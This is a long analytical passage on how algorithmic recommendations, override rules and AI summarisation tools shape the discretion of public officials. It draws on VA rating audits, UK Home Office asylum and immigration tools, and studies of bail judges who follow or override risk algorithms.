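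|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning against rating the same symptoms twice | 25,900 | 61 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Calculated disability rating or diagnostic code | 12,600 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt to consider payments for housebound veterans | 11,400 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning against an unnecessary re-examination | 660 | 137 | 480 | 20 |
| Suggested start date for payments | 160 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 50,800 | 244 | 5,200 | 4,700 |

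The auditors' main finding was that about 9,900 overrides were unwarranted or badly justified. They reported this as 37 percent of the two types of override in which they found problems, but it is 19 percent of all overrides. In nearly half of those 9,900 cases, the rater was right to override and only the written reason was inadequate. About 5,200 overrides, or 10 percent of the total, were unwarranted, which means staff had good grounds for the rest.

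The estimate of 4,700 unwarranted overrides of the warning about double ratings is approximate because it comes from just 11 files. Finding no failures in ten files about housebound payments is also weak evidence of a low failure rate, since a true rate of 20 percent would produce that result about one time in ten.

An overall success rate of 90 percent can hide one kind of override that is usually wrong. Staff were wrong to override re-examination warnings in an estimated 73 percent of cases. One rater ordered a new examination in three months and left a veteran's temporary 100 percent rating in place, although the regulation required a reduction to 10 percent. VA overpaid the veteran by about $16,000 and spent another $490 on the examination. An unnecessary examination can also harm the veteran, who may have to describe a traumatic event again.

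Following the software's suggested start date for payments would often have been a mistake. The inspector general had already reported in 2025 that the tool produced inaccurate dates. All 12 raters in the sample who overrode it were right to do so, and a target for agreement with the tool would have penalised them.

The department's own reviewers found about 56 percent of re-examination overrides accurate, while the VA Office of Inspector General's estimate implies that only 27 percent were warranted. The department was stricter than the auditors on calculated ratings. It judged about 64 percent of those overrides accurate, whereas the auditors found all 24 in their sample warranted. If the true share were 64 percent, the chance of finding 24 warranted overrides in a row would be less than 1 in 40,000. The two reviews covered different samples, and "accurate" may be a harder test than "warranted".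 Even so, a rater could not tell from these results which standard she had to meet.

She also had no written guidance. The software required a reason for every override, but there was no published rule on what a good reason should contain. When the auditors asked, VA officials said the reason should show that the action "has a correct, acceptable, or reasonable basis". Local quality teams began reviewing overrides in 2018, but the department dropped the procedure in 2019 after finding that it was inefficient and that most overrides were correct. One office had more than 15,000 overrides still awaiting review. Some staff told the auditors they assumed they were overriding the software correctly because they had heard no criticism.

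This audit covered only overrides, so it missed the software errors that raters accepted. Those errors could easily outnumber the unwarranted overrides. If raters accepted ten outputs for each one they overrode, they accepted 508,000 in all. An error rate of only 2 percent among those outputs would mean about 10,000 accepted errors, nearly twice the number of unwarranted overrides.

VA accepted the auditors' recommendations. It planned to publish guidance on reasons for overriding the software by the end of July 2026 and to restart reviews of overrides by the end of the year. Raters would then get feedback they have lacked since 2019. But if the new reviews cover only overrides, raters can avoid criticism by accepting whatever the software proposes.

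### When only overrides need a reason

Most of these rules make accepting a tool's output less work than overriding it. A VA rater who accepts a calculated rating can move on, while one who changes it must select a reason from a list and write an explanation.

The effect depends on how sure she is. Suppose the decision is yes or no, she thinks there is a chance *p* that the tool is wrong, and a wrong decision costs her *L* points, whether in conscience or in consequences. Writing the explanation takes *k* minutes, and each minute is worth *λ* points to her. Accepting has an expected cost of *pL*. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L* + *λk*. She will therefore override only if

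*p* > ½ + *λk* / 2*L*

If an employee doesn't have to write an explanation, she overrides the tool whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If an explanation takes ten minutes, each minute is worth one point and a mistake loses her 20 points, she overrides only when she is more than 75 percent sure the tool is wrong. If a quota then doubles the value of her time, the threshold rises to 100 percent and she never overrides.

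The same ten minutes make little difference when a mistake matters a great deal to the official. If she weighs it at 200 points, the threshold for overriding the tool is only 52.5 percent. Requiring reasons only for overrides therefore discourages them most in cases that seem minor to the official, including some that are not minor to the claimant.

There is still a good case for asking staff to explain their overrides. In an office that handles 1,000 claims and overrides the tool in 50, ten-minute explanations for the overrides take about eight hours. Explaining every decision would take 167 hours, and most of the explanations would be copies of one another. An override is also more informative than an acceptance, because it may point to a fault in the software. Some overrides are mistakes, as VA's re-examination cases show, and a rater who has to write down why a veteran needs a new examination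 may notice that the veteran doesn't need one.

These benefits depend on people giving real reasons and on someone reading them. At VA, many of the reasons were inadequate and nobody regularly reviewed them. Raters spent time complying with the rule, but the department learned little from what they wrote.

### The Home Office's enforcement tool

The British Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. The software applies fixed rules to people's records and recommends an action, such as preparing someone for removal from the country. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.

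Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), which the campaign group filed with the data protection regulator, objects to "design nudges" that encourage staff to accept the tools' recommendations. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation must explain why, but one who accepts it need not. In the part of IPIC that deals with preparing removals, staff have 20 days to reverse a rejection but only five to reverse an acceptance. Much of the complaint's evidence comes from training materials that Privacy International obtained under freedom-of-information law.

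The Home Office disputes that staff are under pressure to accept the tool's recommendations. In a case about the release of documents, it told the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. It added that nothing happens after an acceptance until a member of staff enters the action in another system. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) accepted the Home Office's description of the tool. But the ICO was deciding whether publishing more of the documents would help people evade immigration control, so the notice is not a finding that caseworkers check recommendations properly. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, the Home Office also replied to a report by the Open Rights Group, a human rights organisation, that AI does not replace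 human decisions.

The absence of a target distinguishes IPIC from what STAT reported about naviHealth, but it does not remove the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation. That difference may be smaller than it looks. Someone who rejects a recommendation has to choose a reason from a drop-down menu, which takes seconds, and update other records, but accepting one also involves using another system before anything happens. A fair comparison would measure the total time for each choice.

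The Home Office says it collects reasons for rejections to find faults in the rules and data. Its evaluation of an early version reported that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and it recommended changing the menu. A menu like this lets users reject quickly, but designers learn little from it.

The same evaluation recorded an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working. Privacy International takes this as a sign that the Home Office recognised the risk of rubber-stamping, but staff may equally have accepted more recommendations because IPIC's were better. In a statement that Privacy International published, lawyers for people affected by the tool say officials sometimes accept its recommendations without giving reasons. The rules allow this, and a caseworker may have thought hard without writing anything down. The Home Office could test the effect of the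 rule by asking a random half of its caseworkers to give a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation, then having independent reviewers judge both groups' decisions.

Review is more lopsided for a related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep a GPS ankle tag or move to a device not fixed to the body. Privacy International says the training materials suggest that quality reviewers can return a decision for amendment if it moves someone off an ankle tag, but can only send a feedback report if the caseworker keeps the tag. On that account, a caseworker who follows a recommendation to keep the tag avoids the risk of having to redo the case. The tool also has no option to recommend ending monitoring, and officials ended it in only 0.9 percent of cases over three months. Nobody has established how many of the people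 in those cases should have been free of monitoring, so the figure does not show how many decisions were wrong.

### How a recommendation shifts the blame

An official may follow a tool's recommendation even when writing a reason for overriding it would take no time, because she would bear the blame alone if she overrode it and the case went badly. Following the recommendation lets her say that she did what the system advised.

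Let *A* be the harm to her from mistakenly accepting the tool's advice and *O* the harm to her from mistakenly overriding it. If we ignore the time that explanations take, she overrides only when *p* is greater than *O* / (*A* + *O*). If people would blame her three times as much for a mistaken override as for a mistaken acceptance, she has to be more than 75 percent sure that the tool is wrong, which is the same threshold as with the ten-minute explanation.

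Albright, an economist, looked for this effect among Kentucky judges who set bail. Bail decisions suit the question because people can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but they can't find out whether a detained defendant would have caused trouble.

Kentucky was unusual in introducing risk predictions and recommendations at different times. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the state had used scores to assess defendants' risk since 1976. In June 2011 it began advising judges not to set money bail, which defendants must put up to leave jail, for those with scores below a cut-off. Albright could therefore compare decisions above and below the cut-off, before and after the change.

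Albright found that lenient recommendations for lower-risk defendants increased lenient bail by 50 percent. If judges had used the system only to predict who would misbehave, the recommendations should have made no difference, because the scores already contained that prediction. Albright concluded that the recommendations gave judges "cover", meaning that judges who followed them would face less blame for visible mistakes. The increase does not by itself prove that judges were thinking about blame, since they may also have read the recommendations as official policy that they ought to respect.

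However, judges often did not follow the recommendations. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal policy organisation, calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed them. It rose by four, from 63 to 67 percent. This is compatible with the 50 percent increase, which is relative and could mean, for example, a rise from 20 to 30 defendants in every 100. The studies also measure different outcomes, since a defendant who pays money bail is released without having received lenient bail. The four-point rise also includes the effects of everything else that happened in Kentucky's courts over the period, which Albright's comparison tries to exclude.

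Shared blame is not always harmful. When the tool recommended release, a Kentucky judge who thought a defendant was safe to release but feared the headlines if she was wrong could act on her own view with less risk. The recommendation may have relieved her of a pressure unrelated to the case. A tool that recommends enforcement would have the opposite effect. An IPIC caseworker who doubts a recommendation to prepare someone for removal can cite the recommendation if she accepts it. If she rejects it and the person later commits a crime, the log will show her decision and her reason. No comparable study has tested whether this affects IPIC's users.

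Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Having to give a written reason might have made the judges reconsider in those cases, and would have left a record for others to examine. But if a tool recommends detention or removal, the same requirement would put the extra work on officials who want to be lenient.

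## Where the tool sits in the workflow

Rules about overrides matter only once an official receives a recommendation. By then, other people and software may have decided which case she opens, what the file contains and which part she reads first. Any of these earlier steps can settle the outcome without giving her anything to override.

In the British asylum system, the Home Office has put AI tools in the middle of the process and kept a trained official at the end. In a hypothetical case, a woman claims asylum after police in her country broke up a protest. She says in her interview that they held her overnight. Later, when the official asks about her family, she mentions that officers came back for her a month afterwards and took her brother instead. Asylum depends on the danger she would face if she returned, so the second visit is probably her best evidence. If the official who decides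 the claim notices it, she has the legal power to give it full weight.

### Which cases an official gets

Officials rarely choose their own files. Tuckett (2026), the government's independent borders inspector, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* that since July 2024 the Home Office had given priority to claimants who receive state support or housing, to cut hotel costs. Other claimants may have waited longer as a result, including people from countries whose nationals' claims usually succeed.

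Anyone can read and dispute a policy like that, but it is harder to dispute choices that software makes claim by claim. In 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, tried using machine learning to choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims contain an error and staff have time to review 1,000. If they picked claims at random, they would find about 50 errors. If a model chose the claims and 200 of them contained errors, staff would find four times as many, which is a good reason to use one. Each reviewer would keep all her discretion over the claims she received. But 800 people with correct claims would have to answer questions and send in documents, and 300 claims with errors would not be reviewed. If the model were designed to find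 overpayments, reviewers would also see few people who were getting too little, and might conclude that such cases were rare. The overall pattern could be unfair even if reviewers decided every claim they received correctly.

An earlier model at the same department flagged applications for advances on a first Universal Credit payment. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported an internal analysis that found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in how the model selected people. The department said that a person still made the final decision. That person can clear a claimant the model wrongly flagged, but only after the claimant has gone through the check, and can't act on claims that are never sent to them.

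Das, Tessono and colleagues describe a similar shift in their study of Canada's register of federal AI systems. They find that judgment is moving from the final decision to earlier steps, where software sorts and flags the material that gets officials' attention. The study relies on the agencies' own descriptions, so it is a better guide to where agencies have put the tools than to how staff respond to them.

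Software that directs attention can also improve decisions. The child protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial protected children better when they had a risk score, but they still discussed every report. If only high-scoring reports had reached the morning meeting, the teams would have had no chance to notice when a caller said something new about a low-scoring family.

Selection can also happen inside the asylum system. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists tools the Home Office is testing or using to estimate asylum seekers' ages, as well as the IPIC tool for immigration cases. An age estimate can affect whether a young person enters the process for children or for adults, before any caseworker considers why they fled.

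### What gets into the record

The woman's official can only weigh what the interview brings out. In 2023 the Home Office introduced a two-hour format for asylum interviews. In Tuckett's survey, 77 percent of decision-makers disagreed that two hours was enough for a thorough interview. His inspectors found files in which officials had asked applicants to limit their answers or had not properly explored important facts. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 it had allowed at least two and a half hours, and up to three where necessary.

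If the interviewer runs out of time before asking about the family, the second police visit is left out of the record, and a tool used later in the workflow cannot recover it. Officials were already losing facts this way without AI.

AI tools can now produce the record too. Many British councils give social workers software that records a conversation, transcribes it and writes a case note or an assessment from the transcript. Swindon Borough Council piloted one such tool, Magic Notes, and reported that the time spent writing up assessments fell by roughly 60 percent. That figure comes from the council and the tool's supplier, Beam, not from an independent evaluator, and it does not measure whether the notes were accurate.

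Every probation officer in England and Wales has a similar tool, Justice Transcribe, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*. The Ministry of Justice estimates that trials saved 25,000 hours over more than 150,000 meetings, or about ten minutes a meeting, and that the tool could free 18,750 "calendar days" a year. If a calendar day means 24 hours, that is 450,000 hours, and staff would have to record 2.7 million meetings a year to save that much at ten minutes a meeting.

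Measuring the minutes saved may miss some of the benefit. One probation officer said the tool finally left time to look at the person being interviewed. An officer who is not typing may notice, for example, that a man goes quiet whenever his brother's name comes up.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed social workers about these tools for *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026). Many welcomed the tools, but some checked and edited the results closely while others gave them a few minutes before putting them on file. One worker described a note that mentioned suicidal thoughts when the client had not talked about suicide. A false statement like this can affect someone for years, because the next worker reads the file without having heard the conversation.

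A good transcript would solve part of this problem, but it would not replace the thinking people do as they write. A social worker who writes her own assessment has to decide what mattered in an hour-long conversation. As she writes, she may notice that the mother's account of Tuesday doesn't fit what the school said, or that she never asked who else was in the house. She has to choose whether to call a child "quiet" or "frightened", and the choice may change the plan for the family. If the software writes the first draft, she edits a text that already contains these choices, and is less likely to look for what it left out.

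This loss is easy to exaggerate. Much writing up consists of copying dates and addresses into boxes, and a tired worker who writes up a visit from memory two days later will make mistakes too. Interviews can't establish how often an AI draft prevents a useful thought, because workers can't report missing a contradiction they never noticed. A council could find out more by asking half of a group of workers to write their own assessments and giving the other half AI drafts, then questioning all of them about the families without their notes.

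### The summary and who checks it

The transcript of an asylum interview can be 50 pages or longer. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to summarise it in a short document. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official guidance on claimants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools between May and December 2024.

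Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32 percent. That implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one, so officials still spent a good deal of time on the evidence. Some said the summary refreshed their memory. The exact saving is uncertain because staff logged their own cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available.

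In the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before an official could use it. They removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. If the woman's summary had omitted the second police visit, a specialist should have caught it.

The pilot's reassuring results therefore apply only to summaries that had passed inspection. Quality reviewers found a similar share of satisfactory decisions with and without the tool, and none of the officials interviewed felt that the summary had influenced a decision. But the pilot could not show what an official does with a summary that lacks the decisive fact, because the specialists had removed such summaries. The interviews could not show this either, because an official who never learned of the brother's arrest cannot know that it would have changed her mind.

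Even after the screening, about six of the 26 users who answered the survey (23 percent) were not fully confident in the information, and only 11 (42 percent) thought the summary gave them the right amount. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, so an official who doubted a sentence had to hunt for its source. Some said they saved little time as a result.

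The tool became operational on 27 April 2026. An MP had just asked what the Home Office was doing to keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. In *Asylum*, his written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) mentioned no screening before use. He relied on the rule that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and on regular quality checks of interviews and decisions. A week earlier, the only error rates he gave Parliament were from the pilot.

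Specialists have since checked a sample, and the Open Rights Group published the results in October 2026 after a six-month investigation. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the results.

| | Pilot, 2024 | After the rollout, April–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Check before officials use a summary | Specialists read every one | None in the minister's answer |
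| Summaries that specialists examined | All | 203 |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at a first stage; 30 of 56 at a second |

It is unclear how the two stages of the later check fit together. If specialists rechecked all 45 summaries that failed the first stage and confirmed only 30 failures, 15 percent of the sample was unusable. If the 30 were additional failures, the share was 37 percent. The pilot figure is lower than both. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but nobody outside the Home Office knows what counts as a failure, and the specialists may have become stricter.

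According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the sample covers 0.3 percent of the summaries from those months. That figure is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases, which looks high because Tuckett reports that the whole queue for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. With 20,000 summaries, the share would be 1 percent. Either way, specialists did not see the great majority of summaries, so if 22 percent of them were faulty, most of the faulty ones went to officials.

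The remaining safeguard is the official's reading of the transcript. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for the tools' suspension, says that caseworkers do not have to verify the output against the original. This is compatible with the minister's answer, since an official can read all 50 pages without comparing them with the summary. The summary may also change how she reads them. If she already believes that the claim rests on one night in a police cell, she may take a line about a brother as family background.

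An official who conducted the interview is more likely to remember him. In Tuckett's survey, 73 percent of decision-makers said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. But decision-makers typically leave after about 11 months, so some claims are bound to pass to a colleague who first learns the claimant's story from the summary.

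An asylum claimant can't correct the AI summary of her interview. Illingworth (2026) notes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that she may correct the interview record but never sees the summary. Norris confirmed that the Home Office does not tell claimants about the tools. The Home Office has also refused to publish the instructions it gives the model. Whoever wrote them chose which kinds of fact a summary should keep. That choice affects every case, as did the one made by the designers of the Dutch student-grant system.

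More evidence may follow. A spokesperson told *WIRED* that the Home Office would publish updated evaluations, and the borders inspector, who is choosing next year's inspections, has asked the Open Rights Group for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

### The policy search

To judge what the second visit means, the official needs to know how the police in that country treat protesters and their relatives. In the pilot, officials using Asylum Policy Search spent 37 fewer minutes per case on this research, saving 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They said 82 percent of their queries produced sufficient information and references. Of the 39 who answered the survey, 79 percent were confident that the tool represented the guidance accurately, but only 54 percent said they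 would keep using it.

A search gives an official what she asks for. If she asks about the treatment of protest leaders, she may get a correct answer that does not help the asylum applicant, who was not a protest leader. If she had read through the whole guidance note, she might have come across a passage on reprisals against families that she hadn't thought to look for. The Home Office requires officials to open the full document, but this helps only if they read beyond the passage the tool found.

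Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that the tool produces "summaries of summaries", because the guidance notes already condense other reports. Each round of shortening can drop exceptions, which asylum claims often depend on. The paper also criticises the search tool for a lack of source references, but the Home Office's evaluation reports that problem with the interview summaries.

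The Home Office had given the search tool to all its asylum units by July 2025. It has no standard operating procedure for the tool, though Norris said that caseworkers had comprehensive training and an inbox for reporting problems. Caseworkers can report only the mistakes they notice, and a missing passage is hard to notice. Norris also said in April 2026 that specialists were still testing the tool. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed by August that the testing was over.

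### The draft and the signature

The Home Office does not allow officials to use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in asylum interviews or decisions, but Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in both. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. In Tuckett's July 2025 survey, 38 of 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones in their interviews or decisions.

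Work pressure is a plausible reason for staff to use AI in a step where their employer deliberately left it out, since a target may leave them too little time for writing. Managers raised productivity targets that same month, and 84 percent of the decision-makers thought that senior managers put quantity first.

In a refusal letter, an official has to explain which parts of the claimant's account she rejects and why. If she writes the letter herself, she may find that she has no good answer to the second police visit. If she instead asks a chatbot to write it from the summary, the letter will address everything in the summary, but it will miss the second visit if the summary left it out.

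If the Home Office refuses her claim, the woman can appeal to an immigration judge. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges are allowed to use a restricted version of Copilot to outline cases, list the issues in dispute and fill in decision templates, but not for analysis. However, listing the issues already involves some analysis. If Copilot lists the issue as whether the police held her overnight, the brother may be left out of the case again unless her lawyer raises him at the hearing.

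Judges may also use the software after they have written a decision, to check it against summaries of the evidence and find omissions. This seems safer, because the judge has already formed a view and the tool can only add to what she considers. But it can't find a fact that the summaries left out.

Suppose the interview, the summary, the search and the draft each have a 90 percent chance of preserving the significance of the second visit, and nobody goes back to an earlier document. The chance that it survives all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. The official who signs is still free to grant or refuse, but in about a third of such cases she decides without her best reason to grant. Her discretion has narrowed even though no tool recommended anything. Going back to the transcript can restore the missing reason, so the rule that she must read all the evidence matters a great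 deal, as does whether she has time to follow it.

A summary that leaves out a contradiction can also help a weak claim. Officials can approve weak claims without AI, too. In the summer of 2025, before the summary tool's rollout, a Home Office team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence.

### Advice before or after the official's own view

When a tool does offer an opinion, it matters whether the official sees it before forming her own. People tend to stay close to the first number or answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked German legal professionals to throw a pair of dice, loaded to total either three or nine, before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who threw a three proposed about five months on average, and those who threw a nine proposed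 almost eight.

Unlike a roll of the dice in a shoplifting case, a tool's assessment usually contains relevant information, so moving towards it may be sensible. But an official who starts from the tool's answer may look mainly for facts that support it, and stop when she has found enough.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of nineteen veterinary radiologists who used an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the tool's findings at the start, while others first had to record a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

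Answering first protected the radiologists' judgment but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. They may have anchored on their first answers. Answering first could lower accuracy when the tool is usually right where people are wrong. It makes most sense where the official knows something the tool doesn't, as the child protection teams did. The experiment was small, and its participants were not public officials.

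English planning offices may soon provide a better test. Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system* describes a prototype that sorts householders' applications, summarises them and gives the planning officer an initial assessment. Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils are testing it, and the government hopes to cut the average case from eight weeks to four. A qualified officer will review and approve every assessment, but she will see the tool's assessment before forming her own view. The councils could withhold a random half of the assessments until the officer has recorded her view, then compare decisions between the two groups. Many applicants would accept some anchoring in return for a decision a month sooner, and the stakes are lower than in an asylum claim.

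### The work of correcting mistakes

Samantha Shorey argues in *AI and Government Workers* (2025), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, that a tool that saves time at one step can create work at another. Public employees have to check the software's output, correct its mistakes and deal with the people affected. Managers may overlook this work because it often falls to someone other than the person who saved the time.

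In the asylum system, a summary saves time when an official reads it, but a faulty one may create extra work a year later at a tribunal. If 22 percent of summaries are faulty, the average saving of 23 minutes disappears once each faulty one adds 105 minutes of work. An appeal takes much longer than that, but many faulty summaries will never lead to a wrong decision.

The Open Rights Group calculated that monthly first asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 percent. The tools may not be the cause, since the queue was shorter and experienced staff kept leaving. Any time the tools saved has not yet made the whole system faster.

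One of Shorey's examples, Indiana, shows how much the division of work can matter. In 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract worth more than $1 billion with IBM to modernise how it decided who could get food stamps, Medicaid health insurance and cash aid. Until then, one caseworker had usually followed a family's case from beginning to end. Under the new system, families sent documents to a central office for scanning and dealt with call centres, whose staff worked through a queue of separate tasks.

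The software was far simpler than today's AI, and it narrowed workers' discretion without recommending anything. A worker who took a call saw one task from one case. If a page was missing, she could not easily tell whether the applicant had forgotten it or the office had lost it, and the system treated the gap as a failure to cooperate. *Automating Inequality* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, describes a woman who lost her benefits after missing an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer, and who won her appeal the day after she died. A caseworker who knew her might have telephoned to find out why she had missed the appointment.

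Eubanks reports that Indiana denied more than a million applications in the first three years, 54 percent more than in the three years before. Applicants, charities and the remaining local staff had to trace lost documents and reopen wrongly closed cases. The state cancelled the contract in 2009 and restored more contact with local caseworkers. Some of the denials were correct, and denials also rise when more people apply, as they did when the recession began. Indiana changed its contractor, its offices and its software together, so the figures do not isolate the harm done by the software.

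## Whether narrower discretion is a loss

Indiana's caseworkers lost much of their discretion, and some people who qualified for help lost their benefits. The usual argument that narrower discretion makes decisions worse has two premises:

1. AI tools and targets lead officials to depart less often from what the software recommends.
2. When officials do depart from a recommendation, they are using knowledge that the software lacks.

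If both are true, decisions get worse as departures become rarer.

The premise about departures is plausible. Kentucky's judges, for example, set lenient bail more often once the state recommended it. One version of Albright's paper gives the increase as 50 percent, but another gives it as 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases.

The premise about knowledge is harder to defend, because some overrides are based on knowledge and others on guesswork. Suppose officials override a tool in 100 yes-or-no cases. In 40 of them they have found a fact the tool lacked, and they are right 36 times. In the other 60 they are following a hunch, and they are right 21 times. Overall, 57 overrides are right and 43 are wrong, which gives 14 more correct decisions than always following the tool. If work pressure stopped only the hunches, the gain would rise to 32. If it stopped only the overrides based on facts,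 there would be 18 fewer correct decisions than if officials always followed the tool. A quota could easily have this worse effect, because officials need time to find a fact in a long file but can follow a hunch immediately.

At the US veterans' agency, auditors judged that about 90 percent of raters' overrides were warranted, which supports the premise. But the raters were applying written rules to facts in a file, and an auditor could check their answers. Officials who have to predict people's behavior may have a worse record.

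### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

The strongest evidence against the premise about knowledge comes from a bail court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and for the risk of missing court, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 12 percent of cases where it recommended release and 54 percent where it recommended detention.

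The law there lets bail judges consider only those two risks, so researchers have a clear standard for evaluating their decisions. It is still difficult to compare judges fairly with the algorithm, because a judge who releases more people may see more misconduct even if she is good at assessing risk, and nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done.

Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. To do this, they had to estimate how low-scoring defendants whom judges had detained would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases more or less at random within each shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly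 everyone with a low score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released is close to the rate for that whole group. The researchers fitted a line through all the judges' results and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone.

By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error is nearly 28 points either way. Angelova and colleagues report the same pattern in their 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version.

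The results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This weakens one possible defence of the judges, that they tolerated missed court dates to prevent serious crime.

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers compared the judges who were probably weak with the rest. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used its inputs similarly, but they differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct.

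The better judges were 9 percentage points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and defendants' finances, and less to race.

The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not measurably change.

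These findings would be hard to turn into a rule that only good judges may override the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too uncertain, and the better group included anyone whose chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. Years of experience did not predict who belonged in that group, though former police officers were less likely to be in it.

The judges also learned little from the defendants. They usually made up their minds before the hearing, which took place by video link and lasted less than five minutes. Most of what they knew beyond the algorithm's inputs came from a written report, which mentioned, for example, whether a defendant was homeless. An official who spends an hour with a claimant has much more information. The study is a better guide to what happens when officials override a tool in a hurry, and many officials work in a hurry when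 they have a quota to meet.

Angelova and colleagues cite mixed results from other fields. Managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees. Doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not suit them.

### Different judges, different results

When officials have wide discretion, a person's result can depend on who handles the case. In one bail court, judges' release rates ranged from just over 70 percent to more than 95 percent, after the researchers accounted for differences between shifts. Defendants were roughly six times as likely to stay in jail under the strictest judge as under the most lenient. Chance explains part of this range but probably not most of it, because the judges averaged about 600 cases each.

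Discretion also left room for racial bias. Only about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk. After a judge handled one of the serious violent cases, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants but did not measurably change for white defendants. In this court, the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

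A tool can reduce differences between judges' decisions, but if its designers misread a rule, it will repeat the error in every case where the rule applies. When judges make different mistakes, a defendant's lawyer can at least point to another judge who decided a similar case the other way.

### What the file leaves out

The premise about knowledge is most convincing where officials deal with people directly. Sometimes they know a decisive fact that a form has no place for. Polish job counsellors, for example, knew that a man was homeless, but their profiling tool did not list homelessness as an answer. The fact can also be too recent, as in the child protection trial, where the risk score did not cover what the caller had just reported.

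Other facts never reach a file because nobody says them. Suppose a woman at a benefits office looks at the man beside her before she answers each question. An official who notices may find a reason to speak to her alone, and may learn that he takes her money. Software that processes only her application form would have no sign of this, because her answers are complete and consistent.

Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the information that the best judges use. This could work for facts that a clerk can record in advance, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. It would not work for the woman's glance, which means something only to a person who is in the room and wonders about it. An official who works from the same file as the tool and never meets the claimant cannot notice such things. She may still read the law better than the tool does, but her overrides need a different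 justification from those of the official at the desk.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Even if a tool made fewer mistakes than officials, claimants might have good reason to want a person to decide. Someone who loses his income has an interest in putting his case to a person who might change her mind, whether or not she does. He would have grounds for complaint if an office ignored his letter, even if it happened to reach the right answer.

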